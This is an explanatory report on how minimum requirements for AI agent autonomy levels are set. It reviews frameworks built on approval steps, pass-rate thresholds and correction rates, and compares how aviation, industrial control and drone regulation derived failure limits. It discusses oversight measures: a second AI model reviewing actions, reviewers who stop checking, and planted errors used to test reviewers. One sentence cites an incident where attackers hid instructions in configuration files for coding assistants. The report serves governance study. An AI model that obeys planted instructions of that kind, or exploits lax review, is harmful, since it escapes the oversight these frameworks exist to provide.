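# Setting minimum requirements for AI agent autonomy levels from failure-rate data

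## What are autonomy levels, and what is a minimum requirement for one?

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions such as running code, sending messages, changing records or paying out money. An autonomy level is a grade describing how much an agent does without a person's involvement and who takes over when it cannot continue. Researchers and companies have proposed many scales of these levels, and several include minimum requirements, which are what somebody must show before an agent may work at a given level. Some requirements are safeguards, such as an approval step. Others are numbers, such as a pass rate of at least 95%. Somebody may have set the number by measuring how often agents fail and working out how much failure is tolerable, or a group of experts may have picked a figure that looked reasonable.

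### One agent, several levels

There is no agreed definition of an agent. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare the definitions of two leading companies. OpenAI stresses that an agent accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own steps and tool use. Lassiter and Bent worry that when researchers use one word for quite different systems, nobody can compare their results. This problem applies to failure rates.

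*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay that several later frameworks borrow from, broadly defines an agent as compound software that contains at least one AI model and acts within some environment. The agent acts through tools, which are programs it can call on, such as a web browser or a payment system. The essay defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design the agent to operate without user involvement, and distinguishes it from agency, the capacity to carry out intended actions. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day with nobody watching has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent with dozens of tools that has to ask before using them has a lot of agency but little autonomy.

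Autonomy in this sense depends on the setup around the model, so one agent can run at several levels. For example, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, lists several permission modes. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Another mode lets it edit files in the working folder without asking. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place, and a further mode skips nearly all checks. The user can switch between most of these modes mid-job with a keystroke.

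In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its agents, Anthropic concludes that autonomy is a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, the product's design and the way the user supervises, rather than a fixed property of the model. According to the study, Claude Code's default settings at the start of 2026 required the user to approve each action, but newer users ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approval, and people with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Current versions start ordinary interactive sessions in auto mode, except in organisations that have applied the configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, where sessions start in Manual mode. A hospital and a software start-up may therefore use the same product and model at different autonomy levels.

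### The five user roles

Feng, McDonald and Zhang base their scale on the role the user plays. To show that this role can vary even when the model, tools and computer stay the same, they give the agent the same request each time, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

| Level | User's role | The user's part in the research task | Control the developer must provide |
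|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans and runs the work; the agent suggests search terms and summarises on request | User-managed planning; the user invokes the agent or approves its actions |
| L2 | Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan, keeps some tasks, delegates others, can take over at any point | Transfer of control in both directions; a shared view of progress |
| L3 | Consultant | Comments on the plan and the references and asks for changes | Ways to give rich feedback, beyond simple approval |
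| L4 | Approver | Supplies a login or key when the agent is stuck; confirms the report's format | Approval for consequential actions; conditions for approval that the user can set |
| L5 | Observer | Watches the activity log and receives the finished report | Emergency off switch |

The steps between neighbouring levels are sometimes small. A collaborator can take over the work, whereas a consultant may only be able to ask the agent to redo it differently. An L3 agent would ask the user what a report should look like, while an L4 agent would choose a casual document in bullet points and ask the user to approve or reject that choice.

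Feng and colleagues use the example to argue that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. A highly capable agent operates at a low autonomy level if it has to consult its user before every action, and a fairly weak one can run unattended on simple, well-defined work. In their view, more autonomy does not make an agent better. They think the risks of L5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, and accept it mainly where the agent works in a sealed environment or where human intervention would make the result worse.

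In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from staff at the oil company ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) grade what an agent can do on one scale and what it is allowed to do on another. They compare the agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a signature first. The two scales are not fully independent, because capability sets a ceiling on permission. An agent in the middle grade for capability can receive at most the middle grade of permission, and considerations such as reversibility and accountability may push it lower. The ceiling seems right, because a developer can choose to let a poor agent run unattended, but how much damage follows will depend on how poor the agent is. So although the autonomy level is a choice, what an agent should have to show before anyone makes that choice is partly a matter of fact.

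Graded scales of autonomy are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment by remote control. Some agent scales borrow from a later scale for driving automation. For example, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the six levels of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard usually called J3016. The SAE levels assign roles to the driver and the driving system but set no failure rates. At Level 3, for instance, the driver's role is to be ready to take over, and a driver who falls asleep still has that role.

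Agent scales based on roles have the same difficulty. Someone who clicks "yes" without reading still counts as an approver. The "autonomy certificates" proposed by Feng and colleagues also have this difficulty. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate in a given environment, based on its own tests and the developer's evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. A buyer could learn from the certificate that the agent does stop and ask, but not how often its actions are wrong, because the role alone doesn't establish that.

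### Required safeguards and required results

Minimum requirements come in two kinds. A required safeguard is something that has to be in place, such as a log, an approval step or a way to roll back an action. A required result is something the agent has to achieve, and the threshold is the number it has to meet.

The right-hand column of the table above lists safeguards but no numbers. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which applies the driving scale to company information systems, adds a log of every recommendation at one level, escalation to a person at the next when the system leaves its permitted domain, and reversibility at the top. In the middle of Zheng and colleagues' permission scale, each action similarly needs human approval, a way back to the previous step, or some other means of limiting the damage. They caution about the word "reversible",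 because a change that a coding agent commits to a source-control system can be undone but commands sent to an industrial chemical process cannot.

Required results call for measurement. *Soei* (2026), a scheme for coding agents, requires an agent's measured scores to meet a target for some of its levels. Feng and colleagues sketch a more general procedure, which they call assisted evaluation. The tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If its accuracy or completion rate reaches a threshold T, it counts as L5. If not, the user starts to approve and reject actions, as at L4, then offers advice, as at L3, and so on down until the agent reaches T. The agent is given the level at which it first reaches T.

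The essay never gives a value for T, the pass threshold. That is understandable in a sketch, but nearly everything depends on it. A low enough T would put every agent at the level where the user only observes, and a very high one would leave most agents at the lowest level. The method is also in some tension with the rest of the essay, because the least help an agent needs to pass measures its capability, which may differ from the level its developer chose. A completion rate also doesn't distinguish a task left unfinished from one done disastrously.

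An auditor can confirm a required safeguard by inspecting the system, but confirming a required result takes trials and a count of the failures. Safeguards are therefore easier to verify, but their presence shows little about how well they work. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem for approvers. A log doesn't prevent failures by itself, though without one there may be no failures on record to count. A sensible failure-rate threshold also depends on the safeguards, because a rate that is harmless with an attentive reviewer may be intolerable without one. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes combining the two kinds of requirement. An agent moves up a level on a particular skill only with evidence of competence at that skill and a recorded human authorisation, and it drops back automatically if quality declines.

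### Failure rates, tolerable harm and calibration

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. An opportunity can be a task, a single action or an hour of operation, and a rate means very little without its unit. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions per task and fails one task in 100, each time because of a single bad action. Its failure rate is 1% per task and 0.025% per action. Both figures are correct, but a vendor would presumably prefer to report the per-action rate because it is lower.

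Sometimes the available data limit the choice of unit. Anthropic could study its business customers' agents only one tool call at a time, because it had no reliable way to link separate requests into a session. A rate per tool call is useful for some purposes, but it does not measure how often a whole job goes wrong for a customer.

The rest of the vocabulary is easier to follow with a case in hand. Imagine a firm whose customer-service agent makes 10,000 refund decisions a month. The natural unit is the decision. Some failures do no damage beyond the task not being done, as when the agent gives up on a complicated claim and passes it to a colleague. A harmful failure is one that does cause further damage, and in this example it means a wrong payment. (Wrongly refused refunds hurt customers too, but the example leaves them aside to keep the counting simple.)

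The firm's tolerable harm, the amount of harm per period that the responsible party has decided to accept, is five uncaught wrong payments a month. Managers chose this limit, and customers or a regulator might have chosen a different one. Tests of the agent could not have produced it. Zheng and colleagues include the same decision in their flowchart, as a step for judging whether the risk is acceptable, and they make it using their company's existing risk questionnaires.

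"Uncaught" matters as well, because a reviewer who spots a wrong payment in time prevents the loss. The share of harmful failures that reviewers stop before they take effect is the catch rate. The firm can give its reviewers more or less to do:

- Under full review, a person looks at every refund before the money leaves.
- Under a 10% check, a person looks at one refund in ten before payment and the others go straight out.
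- With no review, the agent's decision is final and the firm pays.

The model, its instructions and the payment system are identical in all three arrangements. Full review resembles the approver level on Feng and colleagues' scale, and no review resembles the observer level. The 10% check has no obvious place, because their approver steps in when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential, not to review a sample of cases. Their term "user" also fits badly, because they define it as whoever makes the initial request. Here that is the customer asking for a refund, but the person whose attention protects the firm is an employee. It is therefore safer to define a level by the involvement of any person, whether or not that person is the user.

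Calibrating a requirement means choosing its threshold so that agents which meet it cause no more than the tolerable harm in use. (This is different from confidence calibration, a more common phrase in AI research, which means the match between how sure an agent says it is and how often it is right.) A threshold that is too lax leads to false grants, where the firm gives a level to an agent that then causes too much harm. One that is too strict leads to false refusals, where people go on checking the work of an agent that would have done well enough without them. Test results may not hold in use, where the agent deals with real customers, some of whom are trying to cheat it. The refund firm therefore has to find a highest acceptable rate of wrong payments per decision for each of its three arrangements, and it needs grounds for believing that an agent which stays under that rate in testing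 will also stay under it at work.

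## Do current frameworks take their requirements from data or from expert judgement?

Current frameworks take their requirements mostly from expert judgement. Many published frameworks list safeguards for each autonomy level but set no threshold. Some call for a threshold but leave its value open. When a framework does give a pass mark, the people who wrote it usually picked the number themselves, and several of them say so. A few frameworks use measured data, but mainly to describe how agents behave now, which doesn't establish how well they need to behave.

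### Safeguards only

Zheng and colleagues use their company's existing questionnaires to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and they describe two deployed systems that illustrate the factors involved. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could do the whole task on its own, but a person still approves consequential steps because a badly run repair job could corrupt other systems that rely on the data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It only gives advice, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record or undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down a well.

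These reasons are sensible, but they concern how bad a failure would be and whether anyone would notice it. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often repair jobs go wrong. They limit each component's chain of reasoning to three or four steps because language models are less reliable over longer chains, so some experience of failure evidently shaped the design. But without a failure rate, another company can't tell whether a more reliable agent would deserve a higher level.

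Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, define similar autonomy levels for agents that manage computer networks. Each level specifies the tools an agent may use to read, the tools it may use to make changes, and the gates it cannot bypass, such as policy checks, human approval, and a trial rollout to a small part of the system. The definitions include no failure rate. Their survey of 185 records separates tests of actual language-model systems from evidence borrowed from other fields, and they label their own scheme of requirements "author synthesis". They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that look things up and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or run unattended, where a failure-rate threshold would matter most.

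Official texts seem to be no more specific. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) compared several from a bank supervision perspective. They found "no metric, threshold, or benchmark" in frameworks like the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. They say the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but "without a defined autonomy scale". In April 2026, US banking regulators excluded agentic AI from their guidance on model risk.

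According to Hsu and colleagues, the Monetary Authority of Singapore published a reference model for financial agents in July 2026, in which the system checks an agent's identity, authority and risk thresholds before each action. These thresholds can block a single payment, but they don't establish what an agent has to show before it may make payments unsupervised. Singapore also has a general governance framework for agentic AI, which *The Digital Apprentice* cites as an example of guidance that remains "high-level".

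People working on drug development independently reached much the same view. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) compares pharmaceutical rules, ISO standards and the AI Act with what a company would need to validate an agent. It reports that existing guidance covers intended use, data quality and change control fairly well, but "does not yet specify minimum requirements for constraining autonomy".

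### A threshold, but no number

Hsu and colleagues propose to fill part of this gap with an Agent Reliability Profile, a document that makes a testable claim about one deployment. The claim is that the agent works reliably at a stated autonomy tier, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. There are five tiers:

- T0: the agent only reads or suggests.
- T1: it helps with single actions, each of which a person starts.
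- T2: it carries out a task of several steps, and a person approves every material action.
- T3: it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure or meets a defined hazard.
- T4: it acts within fixed limits with no approval at the time, and has to fall back to a tested safe state if it can't continue.

To claim T2, a bank needs both an approval step and evidence that the people approving actions really review them.

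The Profile has pass-or-fail conditions, which Hsu and colleagues call floors, that should be in place before any test runs begin. An agent that misses one gets no Profile, however good its average performance. For a coding agent at T2, the draft lists three floors: the agent must not attempt a catastrophic action during the run, it must not leave its tools in an unrecoverable state, and its "boundary detection" must be "above the mandatory threshold". Boundary detection means noticing that a request lies outside the setting the tests covered. The draft gives no value for the mandatory threshold, either here or in its second example, an agent that sorts alerts about possible financial crime.

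Fixing the floors beforehand is good practice because it stops a bank from looking at the results and then setting the floor just below them, but the bank can still choose a lenient floor in advance. The coding agent's two other floors do amount to a number, zero failures, but zero failures in ten runs is much weaker evidence than zero in ten thousand. The draft lists how many times to repeat a test as an open question.

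The Profile also has three levels of assurance. At Level 1, the bank compiles the Profile from its documents and settings, without running any tests. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent itself, and at Level 3, a qualified independent assessor does the testing. A higher level gives an outsider more reason to believe the result, but it does not necessarily raise the minimum requirements.

One of Hsu and colleagues' research questions is which of the Profile's measures "best predict real incidents". Until someone answers it, a bank cannot work backwards from an acceptable number of incidents to a minimum requirement.

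### Numbers that experts chose

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a certificate for business agents with numerical thresholds. A language model generates test scenarios from a formal description of an industry's rules, and a language model also judges the agent's responses. An agent that passes at least 95% of the scenarios is approved for deployment, and one that passes fewer than 80% is rejected. A human with the right authority must decide on any agent in between.

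Tuan and Sanyal's framework has four autonomy levels, from making suggestions to acting freely within set bounds. Its axiom is that each higher level needs more test scenarios and a higher pass threshold. They call these quantities "engineering inputs" and note that the axiom is not a theorem. The axiom is plausible, but it doesn't specify where the numbers should start or how steeply they should rise. Tuan and Sanyal also give only one pair of cutoffs, not a pair for each level.

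They call those thresholds "illustrative engineering parameters" and say they have not yet calibrated them against incidents in real use. They report that none of their pilot agents reached 95%. Another requirement, that the scenarios cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations, also looks far from being met, since their best method of generating scenarios covered 48.3%.

A deeper problem with a pass rate like this is that every scenario counts the same. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode, meaning it worked on live cases but its outputs had no effect. It handled 27 cases correctly and missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. If that makes 29 cases, the agent scored 93%, just short of approval. Yet Vietnamese law makes the bank liable for a missed match, so the bank would especially want to avoid these failures.

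The 95% threshold also doesn't correspond to any particular amount of harm. If the refund firm's agent got 5% of its 10,000 monthly decisions wrong, and every error was a wrong payment that nobody caught, it would make 500 wrong payments a month, when the firm tolerates five. The real figure might be far lower, because the test scenarios include deliberate attacks and borderline cases that most customers would never present. But nobody has measured how failures in the test relate to failures at work, so the threshold could be much too lax for this firm or stricter than it needs to be.

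*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from Santander's AI lab, gives fuller reasons for its numbers. It sets out a protocol for companies deciding whether to automate a role. Automation must first have an expected net benefit of at least 15%. The protocol then scores the role between 0 and 1 on four risks: loss of unwritten know-how, loss of resilience, regulatory exposure, and loss of trust. Each score must be below 0.70, and a weighted average of the four must be below 0.60. If the role fails a test, the protocol prescribes keeping the human, having AI assist the human, or having a human supervise the AI, depending on which test it failed.

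The scores are weighted sums. For example:

know-how risk = 0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality

Codifiability is the share of the role's judgement that somebody could write down. A role that needs five years' experience and a lot of expert judgement, and where errors have a high impact, scores about 0.56 and passes. A British loan-approval role scores 0.85 for regulatory exposure because it involves credit decisions, sensitive data and a legal requirement for human review, so the protocol has a human supervise the AI. Other inputs include training time, the number of dependent systems and the effect on team morale. None of the inputs measures how often the AI gets the work wrong.

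Rodríguez Arias and colleagues defend the 0.70 threshold in three ways. They argue that automating roles that score above it would conflict with existing or imminent rules in at least one of the countries where they are piloting the protocol. They also argue for caution because a company can reverse a decision to keep a human but can't easily recover lost know-how or trust. Finally, they show that the outcomes for four example roles would not change if the threshold were raised by up to 14%.

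The argument about reversibility is good, but it supports a cautious threshold in general, not 0.70 in particular. The paper places 0.70 at the point beyond which companies have "historically" been unable to repair the damage, and it supports this by citing two books about tacit knowledge. The robustness check is weaker than it sounds because the four examples are so far apart. In the published scores, every result that passes one of the four risk gates is 0.32 or lower and every result that fails is 0.80 or higher, so any common threshold from 0.33 to 0.80 would sort the roles identically. According to the paper, the 0.60 threshold for the weighted average was calibrated against the same four examples, but only one of them reaches that check, and it scores 0.10.

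According to the paper's limitations section, all the weights and thresholds came from consensus within the lab and were "not optimised against ground-truth data". Rodríguez Arias and colleagues are now comparing the protocol with past automation decisions whose outcomes are known, but have no results yet.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* takes an agent's autonomy level as an input rather than setting minimum requirements for it. The user enters the level and scores from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as reversibility and data sensitivity. The framework then returns a risk tier and a list of recommended safeguards. A single score of 3, or the highest autonomy level, puts the agent in the high tier. Agents that score 1 on everything and average below 1.5 are in the low tier, and the rest are in the medium tier.

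The framework includes no derivation of the 1.5 cut-off, but changing it to 1.2 or 1.9 would not move any agent to a different tier. An agent that scores 1 on everything averages exactly 1, and any agent with a higher average must have scored at least 2 on something, which already rules out the low tier.

The scores matter much more, and the developers acknowledge that users may interpret the rubric differently. Their own example shows how easily this can happen. They describe transaction agents as systems that carry out purchases and payments, but give them a 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise. The rubric gives a 3 for "full transaction execution authority", which would have moved these agents from the medium tier to the high one.

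One part of the framework, a checklist of 20 risks specific to coding assistants, draws on publicly disclosed incidents, such as one in which attackers hid instructions in configuration files. Incidents are good evidence that something can go wrong, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many times people used the same tools safely.

### Partial use of data

*The Digital Apprentice* comes closest to a requirement that responds to how an agent performs at work. For each skill, the system divides the agent's outputs into windows of N consecutive outputs and calculates a correction rate:

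ρ(W) = outputs in window W that needed a human correction ÷ all outputs in window W

The agent starts by observing. It then produces drafts that a supervisor reviews in full, then outputs that a person must approve, and finally works alone while a person deals with exceptions. A person alone decides when it may start drafting. After that, each promotion has to satisfy the following conditions:

- The current correction rate is lower than the rate three windows earlier.
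- The current rate is no higher than a fixed cut-off.
- If there is a validated automatic scorer, a set proportion of the outputs clears its quality mark.
- A person has authorised the promotion, and there is a record of it.

The paper gives no value for the window size or the cut-off, so suppose, as an invented example, that each window holds 50 outputs and the cut-off is 5%. An agent that needed six corrections three windows ago and two in the latest window has gone from 12% to 4%, so a person may promote it. The paper does specify the gap of three windows, to allow for normal variation while still detecting real improvement, but it reports no data behind that choice. The rule therefore applies a cut-off set by judgement to measured correction rates.

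As written, the first condition rules out promoting an agent that never needs a correction, because its rate cannot fall below zero. An agent whose true rate stays at 10% would, by chance, show a lower rate in the later of two 50-output windows about 43% of the time. The cut-off would stop many of these agents, so it is the more important of the two conditions, but the rule doesn't specify its value. The rule also counts every correction equally, whether the reviewer fixed a clumsy sentence or stopped a disastrous instruction.

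The paper also discusses a different weakness, which is that a low correction rate may mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking. It recommends monitoring the reviewers, partly by planting errors for them to find. The problem could get worse after the last promotion, when a person looks only at exceptions. Less review means fewer corrections, yet a high correction rate is one of the triggers for moving the agent back down. The pilot doesn't address this because it didn't test the promotion rule. It tested ways of restoring output quality when the topic changed, using 40 to 60 prompts per condition and a language model as judge.

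*Soei* attaches evidence gates to autonomy levels for coding agents and takes baselines for its metrics from 45 real working sessions. One baseline is that an estimated 23.4% of code-editing episodes ended without an independent check after the last edit. Unchecked code may still be good, so this is not a rate of harmful failures. The baseline also doesn't establish an acceptable limit, since a company might decide that the current rate is tolerable or that all agents need closer supervision.

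*LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models* (Tacke, Busch and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from materials science of measuring a safeguard's effect. One agent wrote mathematical models of how materials such as rubber and brain tissue deform. A second agent inspected each proposed model against nine physical constraints and sent it back if it found a violation. The researchers then ran numerical checks on the finished models. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the underlying language model, 90% of the finished models passed every check without the inspector and 95% passed with it. With Kimi K2.5, the inspector raised the share from 47% to 60%.

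The study by Tacke and colleagues shows the trouble with requirements that consist only of safeguards, though it isn't an autonomy framework and sets no threshold. Both versions had the same inspector, so both would satisfy a rule that a second agent must check the work, yet one produced invalid models 5% of the time and the other 40%. Tacke and colleagues also found that the inspector halved the failures for Opus and removed about a quarter of them for Kimi. An organisation that had decided how many invalid models it would accept could use these numbers to judge whether the inspector was enough.

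The table below sorts the frameworks by the origin of their requirements, together with this study.

| Origin of the requirement | Source | What it requires or measures | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards only | Zheng and colleagues | Acceptable risk; approval, reversibility or mitigation in the middle of the scale | The company's existing risk questionnaires |
| Safeguards only | Bilal and colleagues | Permitted tools, evidence and gates for each rung | "Author synthesis" |
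| Safeguards only | NIST framework and EU AI Act, as Hsu and colleagues describe them | Risk-management functions; human oversight of high-risk systems | Official guidance and legislation, with no failure-rate threshold for autonomy |
| Threshold without a value | Hsu and colleagues | Pass-or-fail floors, fixed before testing | A "mandatory threshold" with no number |
| Number chosen by experts | Tuan and Sanyal | Approval at a 95% pass rate, rejection below 80% | "Illustrative engineering parameters" |
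| Number chosen by experts | Rodríguez Arias and colleagues | Four risk scores below 0.70; weighted average below 0.60 | Consensus within Santander's AI lab |
| Number chosen by experts | *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* | Safeguards matched to a risk tier; average score of 1.5 as a cut-off | A synthesis of governance frameworks; no derivation for 1.5 |
| Data in part | *The Digital Apprentice* | A low and falling correction rate, plus human authorisation | Observed corrections; cut-off left open |
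| Data in part | *Soei* | Evidence gates for coding agents | Baselines from 45 sessions |
| Data in part | Tacke and colleagues | Share of valid models with and without an inspector | Numerical checks; no threshold |

None of the pass marks in the table was fitted to outcome data. Fitting one would require a record of how agents with different test scores later performed at work, to find the score above which harm stayed within the tolerable amount. Tuan and Sanyal list this kind of calibration as future work.

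### The case for judgement

These frameworks had good reason not to wait for data, because companies are already deploying agents. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building them, and that the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written, human-reviewed code changes each week. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues think that validating their protocol properly would take matched outcome data from several institutions over at least five years. Somebody has to decide how much autonomy to allow in the meantime, and it is better to make a considered guess and write down the reasons than to guess without much thought.

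Judgement can also cover harms that are too rare to appear in the records. A company can know to restrict an agent's access to the payment system before it has suffered a catastrophic transfer of funds. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* applies this reasoning in its rule that one high score outweighs any number of low ones. Its developers recognise that the rule has a drawback. A decision-support tool that only gives advice is placed in the high tier because it handles regulated data, even though its average score is 1.42. They also mention that the British health service adopted software that listens to consultations despite its high-risk features, and that the software greatly improved efficiency. A strict rule of thumb may delay tools like this, and the false refusals are hard to count because nobody observes what a refused agent would have done.

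Experts are also needed to decide what to measure. The 18 specialists whom Burugupalli and colleagues interviewed described ways a system can fail even when each of its parts works. For example, an agent that ranks hospitals for a clinical trial might read the protocol correctly and retrieve the right enrolment history, but lose information about current capacity when one component passes its results to the next. Each part would pass its own test, but the ranking would still be misleading. Burugupalli and colleagues conclude that validation "requires both measurement and judgement".

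Zheng and colleagues give a different reason for keeping numbers out of the definitions. They worry that levels tied to particular benchmarks or model capabilities will become obsolete as the technology changes. This seems right about benchmark scores, but it applies less to a limit expressed as harm, because five wrong payments cost a firm the same whichever model made them.

Some choices in these frameworks are value judgements, which no amount of failure data could settle. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues give lost know-how twice the weight of lost trust in their average, and they call the ordering "an editorial choice". How much harm to tolerate is also a value judgement.

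These frameworks include no check on whether the expert judgements are right. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues guarantee that two people who enter the same inputs will get the same decision, but several of the inputs are ratings on a five-point scale, and nobody has measured whether two analysts would give the same ratings. They also warn that a company could adjust the settings to "ratify cost-driven outcomes under procedural cover". To address this, they would have someone sign off every change, which makes adjustments visible but can't establish whether the original setting was good.

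It also matters which question the experts answer. If the refund firm's managers say they will accept five wrong payments a month, customers or a regulator can disagree. If they say an agent must pass 95% of its tests, they have combined a view about acceptable losses with a guess about how test failures turn into losses. Data could correct that guess, but only if the managers state it separately.

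## How did other safety fields arrive at their numbers?

Other safety fields derived their numbers from limited measurement and many decisions. Aviation regulators took a rough accident rate from the historical record, decided that new aircraft should do no worse, and divided the allowed rate among possible failures. Drone regulators later borrowed their target from crewed aviation. These numbers also depend on expert judgement, but they come with reasoning that connects an amount of harm to a failure limit, which most autonomy frameworks lack. Anyone with the right data can check some of the steps in that reasoning.

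### Aviation: one in a billion

Airliner designers work to a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). The limit applies separately to each "failure condition", an effect that failing equipment could have on the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. A catastrophic condition would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, traces the number to the British authority that certified Concorde. The JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, from the body that then coordinated European regulators, contains the same derivation:

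| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents from all causes | About 1 per million flight hours | Accident records |
| Share due to aircraft systems | About 10% | Rough estimate |
| Total allowance for systems in a new design | 1 per 10 million flight hours | Decision that new aircraft should do no worse |
| Catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft | 100 | Convention |
| Limit for each condition | 1 per billion flight hours | Arithmetic, after a decision to give each an equal share |

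In one line, 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

Only the first two rows are based on experience, and both figures are approximate. The third is a value judgement, which the JAA defends by saying that it "seems reasonable". Regulators could have demanded that Concorde be ten times safer than existing aircraft, or accepted a worse record in exchange for faster travel.

The JAA admits that it assumed the figure of 100 "arbitrarily", but the assumption had a practical purpose. It lets the team designing the brakes, for example, check its work against its own limit. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether an aircraft met the overall target until engineers had put numbers on every system, which the British authority found impractical. But the overall target holds only if 100 is about right. An aircraft with 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have one systems-related accident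 per million hours, as many as the historical record showed for all causes.

The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed under its guidance have proved acceptably safe in service. Decades of flying are better evidence than the original derivation, but they support the whole method, not just the numbers. For example, a design that met the 10⁻⁹ limit would still not pass if any single failure could cause a catastrophe, almost regardless of how improbable that failure was.

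The limits also depend on severity. The limit is about 10⁻⁷ per hour for a failure condition that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and about 10⁻⁵ per hour for one that would significantly reduce safety margins. Tuan and Sanyal's 95% pass mark for business agents does not vary with severity.

Manufacturers calculate a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour from the failure rates of components instead of demonstrating it in flight, since a billion hours would take one aircraft about 114,000 years. If a catastrophe requires two parts to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the combination should occur once in ten billion hours. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the failures are independent. The FAA warns that one fire or maintenance error can disable both parts, and it expects manufacturers to look for such shared causes.

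### Industrial control: safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a chemical plant gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one below. Each level limits the probability that a system fails when needed, if it has to act only occasionally, or its rate of dangerous failures per hour, if it works continuously.

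| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A hazard analysis determines which level a system needs. Suppose that the pressure in a vessel would become dangerous once every five years, and that the plant's owner will tolerate a rupture once every 1,000 years. The valve may then fail on at most one occasion in 200:

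tolerable frequency ÷ frequency of demands = 0.001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.005

This falls within SIL 2. Plant records may supply the frequency of demands, and test data may supply the valve's failure rate. The standard does not set the tolerable frequency, which others must decide. Each level covers a tenfold range by convention. Bands this wide suit the evidence, because an analyst whose estimate is off by a factor of two will often still choose the right level.

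Analysts who lack good records can use a risk graph instead. They choose a category for how bad the harm would be, how often people are in the area, whether those people could get away, and how likely the event is, and the graph gives the SIL. This resembles the scoring in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, except that a SIL comes with a failure rate that the finished system has to achieve.

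The failure rates apply to random hardware faults, such as a valve that sticks. IEC 61508 handles design mistakes, including software bugs, by requiring more rigorous development methods at higher levels. A plant can therefore have a SIL 3 system without anyone having measured how often its software fails.

### Drones: the level depends on the surroundings

The closest parallel to graded autonomy levels is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method for approving drone flights. JARUS, a group of experts from national aviation authorities, developed it, and the EU and UK have adopted versions of it. SORA assigns each operation a "specific assurance and integrity level", from SAIL I to SAIL VI.

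The operator works out a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and an air risk class from the chance of meeting other aircraft. Some safety measures can lower these classes, which together determine the SAIL. The same drone may have a low SAIL over a remote test range and a high one over a city near an airport. A SAIL is like an autonomy level in that it applies to a deployment rather than a machine.

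EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) includes a target level of safety of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For mid-air collisions, the target is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly keep their aircraft apart themselves, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control does so.

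JARUS chose these values so that drones would pose no more risk to bystanders than crewed aircraft, a level of risk it considered socially acceptable. In a 2024 consultation on design limits for SAIL V and VI, several commenters called the limits arbitrary and too strict compared with crewed aviation. EASA responded that the limits are in line with SORA's target levels, which explains how the limits were derived but does not justify the targets themselves.

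According to the CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, in a version due for amendment in October 2026, the British regulator was helping JARUS update the accident data behind the targets and validate the underlying assumptions. It was already approving flights with the method.

#### Where the tables came from

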